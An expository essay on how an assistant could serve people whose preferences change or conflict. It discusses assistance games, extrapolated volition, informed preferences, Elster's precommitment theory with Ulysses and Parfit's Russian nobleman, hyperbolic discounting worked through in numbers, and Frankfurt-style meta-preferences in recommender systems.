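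In one of their examples, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, a figure chosen here for illustration. If the person makes two paperclips because she likes them best, they are worth 1.04. The robot concludes that she prefers paperclips and makes 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, her own work is worth only 1.00, but the robot concludes that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her action is useful mainly as evidence about θ, and the robot should not assume that it shows what she would choose if no one were watching.

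In this model θ never changes, and only the robot needs to learn it. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the person a "full information agent". *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still assumes that the person knows the objective and the robot doesn't. The original game also can't represent Fred's mistake, because both players see the current state of the world.

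### When the person is also learning

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that people already know what they like. In each round, the person suggests one of several options, and the robot chooses that option or a different one. The person then finds out how rewarding it was. The robot never sees the rewards, so it has to learn what the person likes from their suggestions. Those suggestions can change as the person learns from experience, but how good each option is for them stays fixed.

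If a person knows what they like and only makes occasional mistakes, an assistant can choose whatever they suggest most often. Chan and colleagues prove that this can fail permanently when the person is still learning. Suppose Nadia knows the noodle restaurant well and tries the fish restaurant once, on a bad night. She goes back to noodles, and her assistant takes her repeated requests as proof that she prefers them. It never orders from the fish restaurant, and she never asks for it again, although she might have liked it better. An assistant can avoid this by occasionally ordering each option, less and less often over time, and otherwise ordering what she asks for most. This works as long as she most often suggests the option with the best results so far.

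Chan and colleagues also trained robots to help simulated people choose among four options over 50 rounds, with a reward of 0 or 1 in each round. The table gives the change in total reward compared with no assistance.

| How the simulated person chose | Robot had the right model of their learning | Robot assumed they already knew what they liked |
|---|---|---|
| Usually took the option with the best results so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
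| Repeated an option after a reward, otherwise switched | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Took each option as often as it seemed likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Gave extra weight to uncertain options | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Used a nearly optimal method | −0.71 | −1.50 |

When the robot ignored the fact that the person was still learning, four of the five simulated learners did worse than they would have with no help. The learner that switched after every failure did poorly alone but was easy to help, because the robot could tell from each suggestion whether the last option had paid off. An assistant may therefore find it easier to help a person who reacts openly to each meal than one who quietly weighs up the evidence. But these learners were simple programs, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how real people learn.

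### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky applied the idea to humanity as a whole. He proposed that a future superintelligent AI should initially act on what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. In his proposal, the AI should act where these wishes agree.

This view allows much more to change than an assistance game does. The AI starts with people as they are now and has to work out how their knowledge, reasoning and character would develop. In one example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is to protect other people, but in fact he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of what Fred wants in the relevant sense.

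Yudkowsky calls the difficulty of explaining the extrapolated wish to the person today "distance". Fred would accept the correction about the diamond at once. Other conclusions might take him years of education to understand, and some might be incomprehensible to him. Yudkowsky wanted distant selves to have more power to stop things than to start them. For example, if our far-future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, that may be a good reason not to destroy cheesecakes but a poor reason to fill our lives with them.

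Yudkowsky also thought that ordinary people should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree with. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept his answer. Yudkowsky did not apply this rule to a powerful genie, which he thought should not warn Fred about a dangerous wish and then grant it anyway. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he considered the proposal obsolete almost immediately, because in the essay he had confused a starting procedure for an AI with a description of a good world to live in.

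### Whether informed selves would agree

All of these versions need a reasonably definite answer to what the informed person would want. If learning changes only beliefs, the order in which the facts arrive makes no difference. Suppose two independent inspectors report on Nadia's fish, each with the accuracy assumed earlier. A good report raises the chance that the fish is fresh from 0.5 to 0.8, and a bad one then returns it to 0.5. If the bad report comes first, the chance falls to 0.2 and then returns to 0.5.

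But learning what a life is like may require living it, which can change the person. Sobel himself argued in 1994 that nobody could accurately forecast all their possible first kisses, because after a few they could no longer experience one as someone who had never kissed anybody. He lists Velleman, in *Brandt's Definition of Good* (1988), and Connie Rosati among the critics who doubted that such a complete forecast was possible. One could try to erase the memory of each life before the next begins. But gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of this debate, points out that the person may judge the lives differently at different times, and something then has to combine the judgements.

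Rosati thought the problem was worse for lives that need different characters. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, describes a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. To appreciate both from the inside, an advisor would need a personality so changeable that the advisor might have no settled point of view for preferring either. Rosati also argued that people may not care what their informed selves want. Someone without empathy might be unmoved by the advice of an empathetic self, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order a chocolate pie because an imaginary self loves it.

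Shemmer gives a related case in which the informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but do not require. The informed self wants the actual person to convert too, but it would be unreasonable for that person to convert for that reason alone. This seems right, and it suggests that an assistant should give a forecast more weight when it can also tell the person the reasons behind it.

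Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply to theories that require full information, and that defenders could instead require only what the person is capable of knowing. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, argues that defenders can count a person's ideals among their motivations. A person without much empathy may still want to be kinder, and so have a reason to listen to a more empathetic version of themselves. *Against utilitarianism* reports Stephen Campbell's suggestion that an advisor could compare lives two at a time and rank them accurately enough, as we do in ordinary life. A commenter there adds that if some informed selves recommend one life and others another, we can treat the two lives as incomparable.

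These replies seem good enough for most practical purposes. An assistant planning Nadia's dinner only needs to know whether she would still want the fish if she knew it was stale, not how she would judge every possible life. But if her informed selves disagree about a larger decision, the theory does not determine which of them the assistant should serve.

### Transformative experience

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some large decisions have this problem from the start. A transformative experience teaches someone something they could not have learned without having it, and may also change what they care about. On the Preposterous Universe podcast, she said her favourite example was a one-time chance to become a vampire. Her more ordinary example is becoming a parent.

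Sebo and Paul (2019), in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, separate two difficulties. When an outcome's value depends partly on what it will be like for you, you can't predict that value with good evidence before you choose. And if you expect your preferences to change, it is unclear whether you should decide using only your current ones.

An assistant might reduce the uncertainty by collecting the experiences of many similar people. A person doesn't need to know exactly what parenthood will be like to estimate its expected utility. Suppose they give it a 60% chance of having a utility of 20 and a 40% chance of having a utility of −10. Its expected utility is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × (−10) = 8. Better evidence would make these probabilities more accurate, even if it couldn't convey the experience itself.

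However, the calculation assumes that we know whose scale to use. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes his struggle over whether to adopt a child. He values time with his friends, and being a parent would leave less of it. He has watched some of his friends become parents and come to value time with their child more than time with friends. He can therefore predict the change fairly well, but that doesn't tell him whether to use his present values or the ones he would have as a parent.

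### Changes that information does not explain

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call informed preferences a "partial solution." They point out that Chan and colleagues assume a person has a true set of preferences and gradually discovers it. Similar methods might predict what someone would want after more reflection, but they still don't address genuine changes in values.

More facts may not resolve the disagreement between the earlier and later Alice. Suppose further tests show for certain that she has the condition. With the utilities she had when she made her rule, the burger is worth 10 − 30 = −20 and the salad 4, so she prefers the salad. After she has come to care less about illness, the burger is worth 10 − 5 = 5, so she prefers the burger. The two versions of Alice disagree even though both know everything relevant. If the tests had shown she was healthy, the burger would have been worth 10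 to both.

An assistant that assumes a fixed θ may not notice the change. Suppose it thinks that Alice occasionally orders the wrong meal, and is equally likely to do so whichever meal she prefers. Each burger then cancels out one salad as evidence. If she ordered 90 salads before her taste changed, she would have to order more than 90 burgers before the assistant concluded that she preferred them.

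Defenders can say, as Stigler and Becker did, that many apparent changes of taste involve hidden information, but that won't cover every case. Yudkowsky's proposal comes closer to an answer because it includes the growth of a person's character. When that growth could go in several directions, he wanted the AI to leave the options open. This is sensible when the decision can wait, but less useful for Alice, who is asking for dinner now.

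Midnight hunger is a different problem, because Alice knows as much about her illness at midnight as at breakfast. We could require her informed self to be calm and well fed, but that goes beyond correcting her beliefs and arguably relies on a meta-preference about which of her states should count.

The view works best when a person has made a factual mistake, when their circumstances have changed without their knowing, or when they are still finding out what they like and can try things with little effort or risk. It clearly supports ordering the burger after Alice's second test. In such cases the assistant can usually tell the person what it knows and let them choose again, as Fred's friend could do by opening the boxes. If it can't reach them in time, it has good reason to act on a correction they would readily accept.

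## The view that a person may bind their later self: Elster on precommitment

Alice asked in advance to be refused at midnight, when more information won't help her. If people may bind their later selves, her request entitles the assistant to refuse even while she objects.

The standard example comes from Homer's *Odyssey*. The Sirens sing so enchantingly that sailors who stop to listen never get home. Schelling's *The intimate contest for self-command* (1980) opens with the passage in which the goddess Circe tells Ulysses how to get past them. He must block his companions' ears with wax and, if he wants to listen himself, have them tie him to the ship. When he hears the song, he signals them to untie him, but they tie him tighter and row on until they are out of earshot.

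The economist Schelling later described what such cases have in common in his lecture *Ethics, Law, and Self-Command*. A person knows that their preferences will be different when they make a later decision, and they would choose something else if they could make the final decision now. This description doesn't say why the preferences will differ, and the reason matters a great deal.

### Elster's five conditions

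The philosopher Jon Elster made Ulysses his model of precommitment, or self-binding, in a 1979 book called *Ulysses and the Sirens*. He thought that a fully rational person would not need the ropes. But Ulysses was not helpless either, because he knew his weakness and planned around it. Rothwell (2025), in *Ulysses Rebound*, quotes the five conditions that Elster set for self-binding. In plainer words, they are:

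1. The person makes one decision now in order to make a later decision more likely.
2. If this changes the options they will have later, the new options must not include all the old ones.
3. The decision sets up some causal process in the outside world.
4. The person finds this decision easier than they would have found the later one without it.
5. They bind themselves by doing something, not by leaving something undone.

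The first condition concerns intention. A smoker who throws away her cigarettes has bound herself, but one who forgets them at home has not, even if neither smokes that afternoon. The condition about options excludes ordinary saving, in which people give something up now to have more choices later. On Rothwell's strict reading of this condition, someone who moves their pills to another room is not bound, because they can easily fetch them, but someone who asks the pharmacist to hand out a few at a time is bound.

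Elster required an outside process, which excludes the resolutions he called "decisions to decide". He thought they usually have little effect, because people who need them have often broken earlier ones. His fourth condition rules out plans that are as hard to carry out as the thing they are meant to help with. A gym routine won't help a smoker who lacks the willpower to quit if the routine takes as much willpower as quitting.

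Elster included the last condition because a person's reluctance to leave a situation is no evidence that they would have chosen to enter it. So if Alice's assistant had refused fast-food orders by default, and she had never switched that setting off, she would not have bound herself in Elster's sense.

Alice's actual instruction comes closer to precommitment. She gave it deliberately, it took little effort, and it changes how something outside her will behave. She can still get a burger by phoning the restaurant, but Elster also counted a smoker who tells his friends that he is going to stop. The smoker can still smoke, but no longer "without any sarcastic comments". Similarly, Alice can no longer order a burger without an argument. In 1979 Elster thought that changing the rewards in this way, or changing one's own desires, was probably more important than physical barriers, which are often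 impossible or too costly.

### Reasons and devices

In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to a second book, *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) separates people's reasons for binding themselves from the devices they use. The first chapter, *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), lists the reasons as passion, preference change and two kinds of time inconsistency. People can bind themselves by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, delaying it, or keeping themselves from knowing that it exists.

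One kind of time inconsistency comes from the way people discount the future, which the next part explains with numbers. The other comes from dealing with other people. A general may plan to defend a town, knowing that he would rather retreat if the enemy attacked. If the enemy knows this, they will attack. He can make his threat to fight believable by burning the bridge behind his army, so that it can't retreat.

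The table matches each reason to a device. Most of the examples come from Elster's later textbook, *Explaining Social Behavior*, in which "passion" includes drunkenness. Parfit's case of the man with the land appears in full below.

| Reason | Example | Device | The person's later view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passion | A man who becomes insolent when drunk tells his friends to remove him from the feast | Removing the option | Objects while drunk, agrees when sober |
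| Passion | A drinker locks the bottles in a safe with a timer | Delay | Objects until the craving fades |
| Craving set off by a sight | A diner avoids restaurants that wheel a dessert trolley to the table | Avoiding knowledge | Never feels the craving |
| Discounting | A saver chooses an account with a penalty for early withdrawal | Raising the cost | Objects when the money is within reach, agrees before and after |
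| Dealing with others | A general burns a bridge | Removing the option | Would like to retreat if attacked |
| Preference change | A young man signs away land because he expects to lose his ideals | Removing the option, unless his wife consents | Disagrees, perhaps for good |

The reason for locking a safe affects whether anyone should open it. The drunken guest disagrees with his friends for an evening, and they can expect him to thank them afterwards. The man who has lost his ideals may sincerely disagree with his younger self for the rest of his life. He won't later become himself again, unless we assume that his younger self was the real one.

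Delay is useful partly because it separates a passing urge from a lasting change of mind. Elster describes a cocaine treatment centre in Denver where doctors could write a letter to the state medical board, confessing to drug use and asking to lose their licences. If a doctor tested positive, the centre posted the letter. Doctors could get their letters back by giving two weeks' notice. Many gave notice, but all of them cancelled it before the two weeks were up. Their wish to withdraw was evidently not a lasting change of mind, since someone whose values had changed would have waited out the two weeks. These doctors had all come to the centre for help, though, so their behaviour is weak evidence about people in general.

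Elster was surprised that people seldom use delays to guard against their own passions, since emotions tend to fade quickly. He suggested that they may lack the means. One exception is "covenant marriage", which three American states offer. Couples who choose it typically have to live apart for two years before a divorce, instead of the usual six months. Fewer than 1% of marrying couples choose it.

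### Time inconsistency in numbers

Long before there was a theory of self-binding, the economist Alfred Marshall noticed that poor people preferred to buy coal or alcohol in small amounts, although a larger stock would have been cheaper. They paid extra to avoid being tempted by a larger supply at home. According to Ainslie, in *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, Robert Strotz became the first theorist to trace the need for such measures to the way people discount delayed rewards, in work published in the 1950s.

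Economists usually assume exponential discounting, in which each period of delay multiplies a reward's value by the same factor, d. Suppose a person can have a small reward worth 3 after t periods, or a large one worth 10 three periods later. The ratio of the two values is

10 × d^(t+3) ÷ (3 × d^t) = (10/3) × d³

Since t has dropped out, the person ranks the rewards the same way however near they are. Strotz pointed out that any other pattern of discounting makes preferences inconsistent over time.

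Elster illustrates this with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value quickly at first and more slowly later. In his version, a reward worth A is worth A ÷ (1 + t) to a person who has to wait t periods for it. We can apply this to the same two rewards:

- Six periods before the small reward is available: 3 ÷ 7 = 0.43 for the small one, and 10 ÷ 10 = 1 for the large one
- When the small reward is available: 3 ÷ 1 = 3 for the small one, and 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5 for the large one

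The person prefers the large reward until about 0.3 of a period before the small one arrives, and then switches to the small one. They switch only because the rewards are closer in time. They have learned nothing new, and they would value each reward just as much as before if they received it at once.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

How well a person copes with a change in their preferences depends on whether they foresee it. The economist Peter Hammond contrasted naive and sophisticated choice in a 1976 article on changing tastes. A naive chooser adopts the plan that looks best now and doesn't expect to abandon it. A sophisticated chooser predicts what they will do later and picks the best plan that they will actually carry out. The philosopher Edward McClennen later defended resolute choice, which means adopting the plan that looks best now and carrying it out even if one's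 preferences shift.

Elster illustrates the first two kinds of chooser with a visit to the dentist that would cause 2.75 units of pain today, 5 tomorrow or 9 the day after. With hyperbolic discounting, these count today as 2.75, 2.5 and 3, so tomorrow looks best. But when tomorrow comes, going at once counts as 5 and waiting another day as 4.5, so the naive patient puts it off again and ends up with 9. The sophisticated patient foresees this delay, compares 2.75 now with 9 in two days, which counts today as 3, and goes now.

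Foresight can also make things worse. Suppose the same figures are the pleasure of drinking a bottle of wine this year, next year or the year after. Today, waiting two years looks best, at 3. A naive owner plans to wait, but next year she prefers drinking the wine then, at 5, to waiting another year, at 4.5. A sophisticated owner foresees this, so she compares drinking now, at 2.75, with drinking next year, at 5, which counts as only 2.5 today, and opens the bottle at once.

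McClennen's resolute chooser fits into the same examples. The figures below are what each person actually experiences, without discounting.

| | Pain at the dentist | Pleasure from the wine |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 9, after putting it off twice | 5, in the second year |
| Sophisticated | 2.75, today | 2.75, in the first year |
| Resolute | 5, tomorrow as planned | 9, in the third year as planned |

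Being resolute gets the wine owner the most from the wine, but it makes the patient suffer more than being sophisticated would. Discounting led the patient to plan today to go tomorrow, so keeping to that plan preserves the mistake.

*Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* reports McClennen's view that the later self has an incentive to keep to a plan it no longer likes when resoluteness is best for the person overall. The wine example shows how this might work. In the second year, waiting is worth 4.5 to the owner and drinking is worth 5, so she loses 0.5 by keeping to the plan. But if she were someone who would open the bottle in the second year, she would have foreseen this and drunk it in the first, leaving her second-year self with no wine.

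One could reply that in the second year she still has the bottle, and she can't change the fact that she didn't drink it earlier. Elster would probably have agreed. Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, explains that Elster doubted whether anyone can choose against their strongest preference at the time. On this view the owner needs an outside device, such as asking the seller to store the bottle. A small penalty for opening the wine in the second year would also work, since any penalty above 0.5 would make waiting more attractive.

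Elster did describe one method that needs no device. He used to cycle home up a steep hill, and halfway up he would be tempted to get off and walk just this once. He kept going by telling himself that if he gave in today he would give in every day. This turns many small choices into one large one. If the choice between the rewards of 3 and 10 comes up twice, six periods apart, two small rewards are worth 3 + 3/7 = 3.43 at the start, and two large ones are worth 2.5 + 1 = 3.5. The large rewards are therefore worth more when the two choices are made together, although in the first choice alone the small reward is worth more, at 3 against 2.5.

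Elster admitted that the reasoning was false, since getting off once would not have forced him to get off the next day. Such rules can also become absurdly rigid. In another of his examples, a person who has vowed to brush their teeth every night walks five miles through a blizzard to buy a toothbrush.

### The Russian nobleman

The hardest precommitment case comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and Beck (1989) quotes it in full in *Parfit and the Russians*. A young Russian socialist will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him and that, if he loses them, she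 should think of him as having ceased to exist.

Years later he inherits the land, no longer believes in giving it away, and asks her to revoke the document. She refuses. She made her promise to the young man, and she thinks the man in front of her cannot release her from it. Parfit approves of her reasoning. He holds that a person's identity over time consists of psychological connections, such as memories and intentions, which can be stronger or weaker. If these connections become weak enough, we can speak of an earlier and a later self.

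The older man's judgement is sound. He is sober, he has had years to think, and he won't wake up the next morning regretting that he kept the land. His wife can believe she is helping him do what he really wants only if she decides that what he really wants is what he wanted at twenty-five.

Beck points out that Parfit's argument can be turned against the younger man. If the two are different selves, and one self's promise cannot bind another, then the younger man had no right to give away the older man's inheritance. The wife has also aged by perhaps twenty years. If time has made her a new self too, her younger self's promise no longer binds her. If we say enough of her has survived to keep the promise in force, the same is true of her husband. He still has many of his memories, projects and character traits, so he keeps some right to release her.

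Calling the older man someone else therefore seems to weaken the case for binding him. Binding him is easier to defend if he is the same person, because people generally may make long-term decisions about their own lives, but then he also seems entitled to change those decisions. The wife's best argument may be that her promise, unlike Alice's rule about fast food, would benefit other people. If the peasants have planned around getting the land, she has a reason to keep the promise whichever self she owes it to.

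Elster's list of reasons suggests some variations on the case. Suppose the young man worries that sudden wealth will dazzle him for a few weeks. This is a passion, and a document he could revoke after a year would protect him well enough. Or he may expect to remain a socialist but never get round to signing anything. The automatic transfer then solves a problem of discounting, and the older man will be grateful for it. Or suppose he keeps his ideals but learns that moneylenders would seize the land from the peasants within months. Given this new information, his wife should let him revoke the document, because the young man would have wanted the same. In each of these variations, unlike in Parfit's original, she can appeal to something he accepts at both ages.

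### Whether the earlier self deserves to win

Precommitment gives the earlier decision priority, but earlier decisions are often worse. Bagchi, in *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People*, argues that theories of promising overstate how much long-term commitments support our freedom. People continually revise their values and plans, and a binding promise serves the older ones at the expense of the newer ones.

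Verbeek answers that the earlier self has authority only when it is better placed to judge. He retells the Ulysses story with an office worker who passes a bar called the Sirens on his way home to dinner. The worker knows he will prefer the bar when his friends call out to him. He decides in advance to walk past, because he has good reason to distrust a judgement made at the door under their influence. Verbeek draws on the philosopher Govert den Hartogh, who compares the earlier decision to a doctor's orders. We follow these because the doctor probably knows better, and we stop if we find reason to think otherwise.

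Verbeek contrasts this with Mark, who is eleven and thinks girls are disgusting. Mark has noticed that older boys think differently and expects he will too. He would be foolish to bind himself to avoid girls for life, because he has no reason to think his judgement at sixteen will be worse. What is good for him will have changed. The contrast explains why Alice's breakfast self should prevail over her midnight self, but it doesn't give her breakfast self authority over a later Alice who has calmly come to care less about her health.

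*Binding the Self* (2023) reaches a similar result by looking at values instead of judgement. It argues that a person can authorise someone to ignore their later wishes only if the earlier instruction better expresses the values they still hold by then. Alice still values her health at midnight, so her rule meets this condition. The Russian is no longer a socialist, so his document apparently fails, and his wife should release him. He could object that he foresaw this change and asked her not to treat his later values as his own. But accepting that objection would allow any young person to declare their present opinions permanent.

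Another approach is to ask a third, still later self. Hinchman (2010), in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, argues that a person who makes a commitment aims to satisfy a later perspective that looks back on both the planning and the acting. For Alice, this would be her perspective the next morning. But binding can produce the approval that is supposed to justify it. Gerald Dworkin had suggested that parents may overrule a child if the child will eventually see that they were right. Elster replied in 1979 that nearly any upbringing, if continued long enough, could produce an adult who approves of it. Likewise, the Russian might come to be glad of a simpler life if he lost his land, or equally glad to have kept it.

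### New information and the enforcer

A device that binds Alice at midnight may still bind her after the second medical test, when she no longer needs it. Verbeek thinks a person should resist reconsidering a plan unless something new turns up. Even then, he thinks, they may have reason to keep to it if time is short and mistakes are likely. But a lock stays shut even when something new has turned up, unless someone with the key notices and opens it.

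Rothwell discusses the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's example of a drinker who gives his car keys to a friend for the evening. Waldron doubts that this meets Elster's condition about causal processes, because it depends on the friend's judgement, which the drinker doesn't control. He imagines that the drinker's baby falls ill at a party where everyone else is drunk or has no licence, an emergency for which a mechanical device would be too rigid. Rothwell replies that the drinker's loss of control is the point of the arrangement, and that the drinker and his friend could still renegotiate if something so unexpected happened.

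If a friend can reconsider, the drinker can try to talk the friend round. In one of Elster's examples, the poet Samuel Coleridge, who was addicted to opium, hired a man to keep him out of druggists' shops by force. When the man barred his way, Coleridge said that a shocking emergency had arisen, that his earlier instructions no longer mattered, and that he would sue for assault. Elster concludes that enforcers need to be independent of the people who instruct them.

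The other story is about Mao Zedong, who had told his staff to ignore any orders he gave after taking sleeping pills. One night, after taking them, he told an aide to invite the American table tennis team to China. The aide asked whether the order counted, and Mao said it did and told the aide to hurry. The standing order meant the aide should have ignored that answer too, but obeying it seems to have turned out better, because the invitation led to the first relations between the two countries.

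Pelc (2026), in an essay also called *Ulysses Unbound*, says he often asks his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. In Homer's story they have unusually good grounds for trusting the earlier one. Circe has described the danger in advance, Ulysses has told them that he will ask for release, and the order lapses once they pass the island. The wax in their ears also keeps them from hearing his arguments. The man Coleridge hired had none of these advantages, and Coleridge could always claim an emergency, which might be real.

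A delay leaves the enforcer less to decide, because they don't have to know whether the person's taste has really changed. Suppose the person with the rewards of 3 and 10 must order the small one six periods ahead. The small reward is then worth 0.43 to them and the large one 1, so they choose the large one and nobody has to refuse them anything. If their taste has really changed, so that the smaller reward is now worth 12 to them, it is worth 12 ÷ 7 = 1.71 at that distance and they choose it. However, a delay doesn't help in Waldron's emergency, and a person with a long addiction or depression may still ask for the wrong thing when the delay ends.

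### Constitutions, and rules that a company enforces

In 1979 Elster extended his theory from individuals to societies, suggesting that an electorate uses periodic elections to protect itself from its own impulsiveness. The idea that a society can bind itself was already popular. The American senator John Potter Stockton had called constitutions chains with which people bind themselves in their sane moments. By 2000 Elster had changed his mind, and he wrote of his claim about elections, "Obviously, no electorate ever did anything of the kind."

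Elster credited the historian Jens Arup Seip, who had told him that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others. Elster thought this was too strong but closer to the truth than his old view. A majority that writes a constitution binds the minority, and the living bind future generations. The people who write a constitution may also need restraint themselves, since nations tend to write constitutions in turbulent times. A society also has nothing outside itself to enforce its commitments, apart from international bodies that can at most discourage it from breaking them. Elster added that even Ulysses restrained others as well as himself, by putting wax in his rowers' ears.

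Rothwell thinks Elster conceded too much. Elster seems to have forgotten that his first book counted a friend's sarcasm as a form of binding, so a constitution can bind without making anything impossible. But this answers only the worry that constitutions are too weak. Rothwell deals with the other worry by denying that people must choose their own commitments, which is hard to accept as a defence of self-binding.

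The retraction has mixed implications for a rule that a company's system enforces. A company is outside the user, whereas nothing is outside a society, and one customer would find it harder to overrule a company than Coleridge found it to overrule his hired man. In that respect the company may be a good enforcer. But whether the user is binding herself depends on who made the rule. Missouri lets compulsive gamblers put themselves on a list that bans them from its riverboat casinos for life, which Elster calls "state-assisted self-paternalism". He distinguishes this from ordinary paternalism, as when a state makes everyone wait to buy a gun. If Alice writes her own rule and the assistant enforces it, she is like the gambler who signed the list. But if the company decides that all users with a health condition should eat salad, it is binding others, even if they clicked to accept its terms.

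Unlike a rope, a company also has a financial interest in which commitments it enforces. A company that earns a commission on each delivery will lose money by holding Alice to her rule, while one that sells annual subscriptions will gain by holding her to those. It may therefore be tempted to enforce commitments selectively. It can also rewrite its system at any time, much as a legislature can amend a constitution, and so end the rule without any decision by Alice. Elster noticed a similar weakness in a Norwegian law that lets people commit themselves to three weeks of psychiatric treatment. The law allows doctors to keep a patient who asks to leave early but doesn't require them to. He thought it would work only if patients could sue a hospital for releasing them at their own request.

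## The view that wants about wants should decide

We could settle Alice's midnight request by asking which of her present wants she would rather act on, instead of enforcing her earlier decision. She wants a burger, but she would rather act on her concern for her health, so the assistant should refuse. If a year later she cares less about her health and is content to follow her appetite, the assistant should place the order despite her old rule. Both results seem right, and the assistant doesn't have to decide whether the earlier or the later Alice is in charge.

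### Frankfurt's three addicts

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt set out the best-known version of this idea in a 1971 essay, which Watson (1982) reprinted in *Free Will*. Frankfurt was asking what makes a person's will free, not whose wants an assistant should serve. He imagined three men who have the same physical addiction and all take the drug.

The first addict hates his addiction. He wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain, but his craving is too strong. The second is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it began to fade. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. He may plan carefully how to get the drug, but he never considers whether he wants to be moved by his desire for it.

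We could not tell the three men apart from a record of what they took. But Frankfurt thinks the unwilling addict can truthfully say that he takes the drug against his will, because he has sided with his desire not to take it. In later lectures, Frankfurt (2005) traced this to our ability to step back from what is going on in our minds and approve or disapprove of it.

A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. In another of Frankfurt's examples, a doctor who treats addicts wants to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients, but he does not want to take it. An assistant that missed this distinction might offer him the drug. When a person also wants the desire to be the one that moves them to act, Frankfurt calls this a "second-order volition."

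### A book or an hour of videos

Cosmos Institute's *What You Want To Want* applies Frankfurt's idea to social media, asking whether we endorse our appetite for Twitter when we reflect on our desires. Suppose, similarly, that Maya has a free hour every evening. She prefers watching short videos to reading a book, but she wishes she preferred the book.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey found a way to write this down in a 1974 article, *Preference among Preferences*. In his theory, people have preferences between propositions, which are statements that can be true or false. "Maya prefers videos to the book" is itself a proposition, so she can have a preference about that too. If V stands for watching videos, B for reading the book and ≻ for "is preferred to", then Maya's position is:

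V ≻ B

(B ≻ V) ≻ (V ≻ B)

The two lines don't contradict each other, because the first compares activities and the second compares preferences.

Suppose an hour of videos is worth 6 to Maya, an hour of reading is worth 4, and being someone who prefers reading would be worth another 3.

- She prefers videos and watches them: 6
- She prefers videos but reads anyway: 4
- She prefers the book and reads it: 4 + 3 = 7

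Maya would gain from a change of taste, but an assistant that simply replaced her videos with a book would leave her with the worst of the three results. It would do better to suggest a novel that might get her to enjoy reading. *Second-Order Preferences and Instrumental Rationality*, a 2011 article, argues more generally that second-order preferences do not trump first-order ones and matter only for actions that change or maintain a person's preferences.

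These figures assume that Maya wants to come to like reading. She may also have a second-order volition, wanting to read tonight even though she would enjoy the videos more. In that case, reading against her inclination has a value that the figures leave out, and the assistant has a reason to suggest the book now. The assistant needs to find out which she means.

The economist Amartya Sen had a different complaint, which was that standard theory used a single ranking of the options to represent a person's interests, welfare, moral views and actual choices. In a 1977 passage quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he wrote that someone with no use for distinctions between these things "must be a bit of a fool". He proposed letting people rank whole rankings.

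Suppose Maya could also spend the hour phoning a friend. There are six ways to rank the three activities, and her actual ranking is videos, phone, book. In Sen's approach, she ranks the six rankings by how much she would like to have each one. She might place "book, phone, videos" at the top and her actual ranking at the bottom. She doesn't have to compare all six. She can also say that a ranking with phoning her friend first would be an improvement, even if it isn't ideal.

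If Maya says only that she wants to prefer the book to videos, she leaves the place of the phone call open. Haret and Wallner, in *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences*, look for the smallest change that fits an instruction like this, as Hansson did, and measure it by counting the pairs of options that swap places:

| New ranking | Pairs that swap |
|---|---|
| Book, videos, phone | 2 |
| Phone, book, videos | 2 |
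| Book, phone, videos | 3 |

The third ranking changes more than it needs to. To choose between the first two, the assistant has to know whether Maya would rather give up her preference for the phone call over the book or her preference for videos over the phone call. Haret and Wallner adopt Sen's idea that preferences over the comparisons themselves should decide this.

### How AI systems could use meta-preferences

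Suppose one recommender gradually leads Maya to love novels and another leads her to love gambling videos. Franklin and colleagues argue that we need meta-preferences to judge such changes, because her tastes before and after don't show which change she would welcome.

Franklin and colleagues also argue that informed preferences depend on meta-preferences. To work out what a person would want under ideal conditions, someone has to choose the conditions, and the usual choices are full information, plenty of time and no pressure. But some people feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives, and the paper cites evidence that emotional decisions can be more consistent than unemotional ones. A developer who defines Maya's ideal self as calm and unhurried has therefore taken a side on a question Maya may have her own views about.

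Ashton and Franklin apply the argument to systems that choose what people see online in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022). One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't, because he feels he is missing out on good food. He would welcome a recommender that led him to like them. One technical proposal is to penalise a recommender for causing any shift in taste that random recommendations would not have caused. Ashton and Franklin object that this rule would penalise welcome and unwelcome shifts alike.

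They suggest that a recommender could ask for consent before showing someone content likely to change their preferences, much as film ratings warn viewers about what a film contains. They admit that this would not end manipulation, because the recommender could first change the person's meta-preferences and then get consent for everything else.

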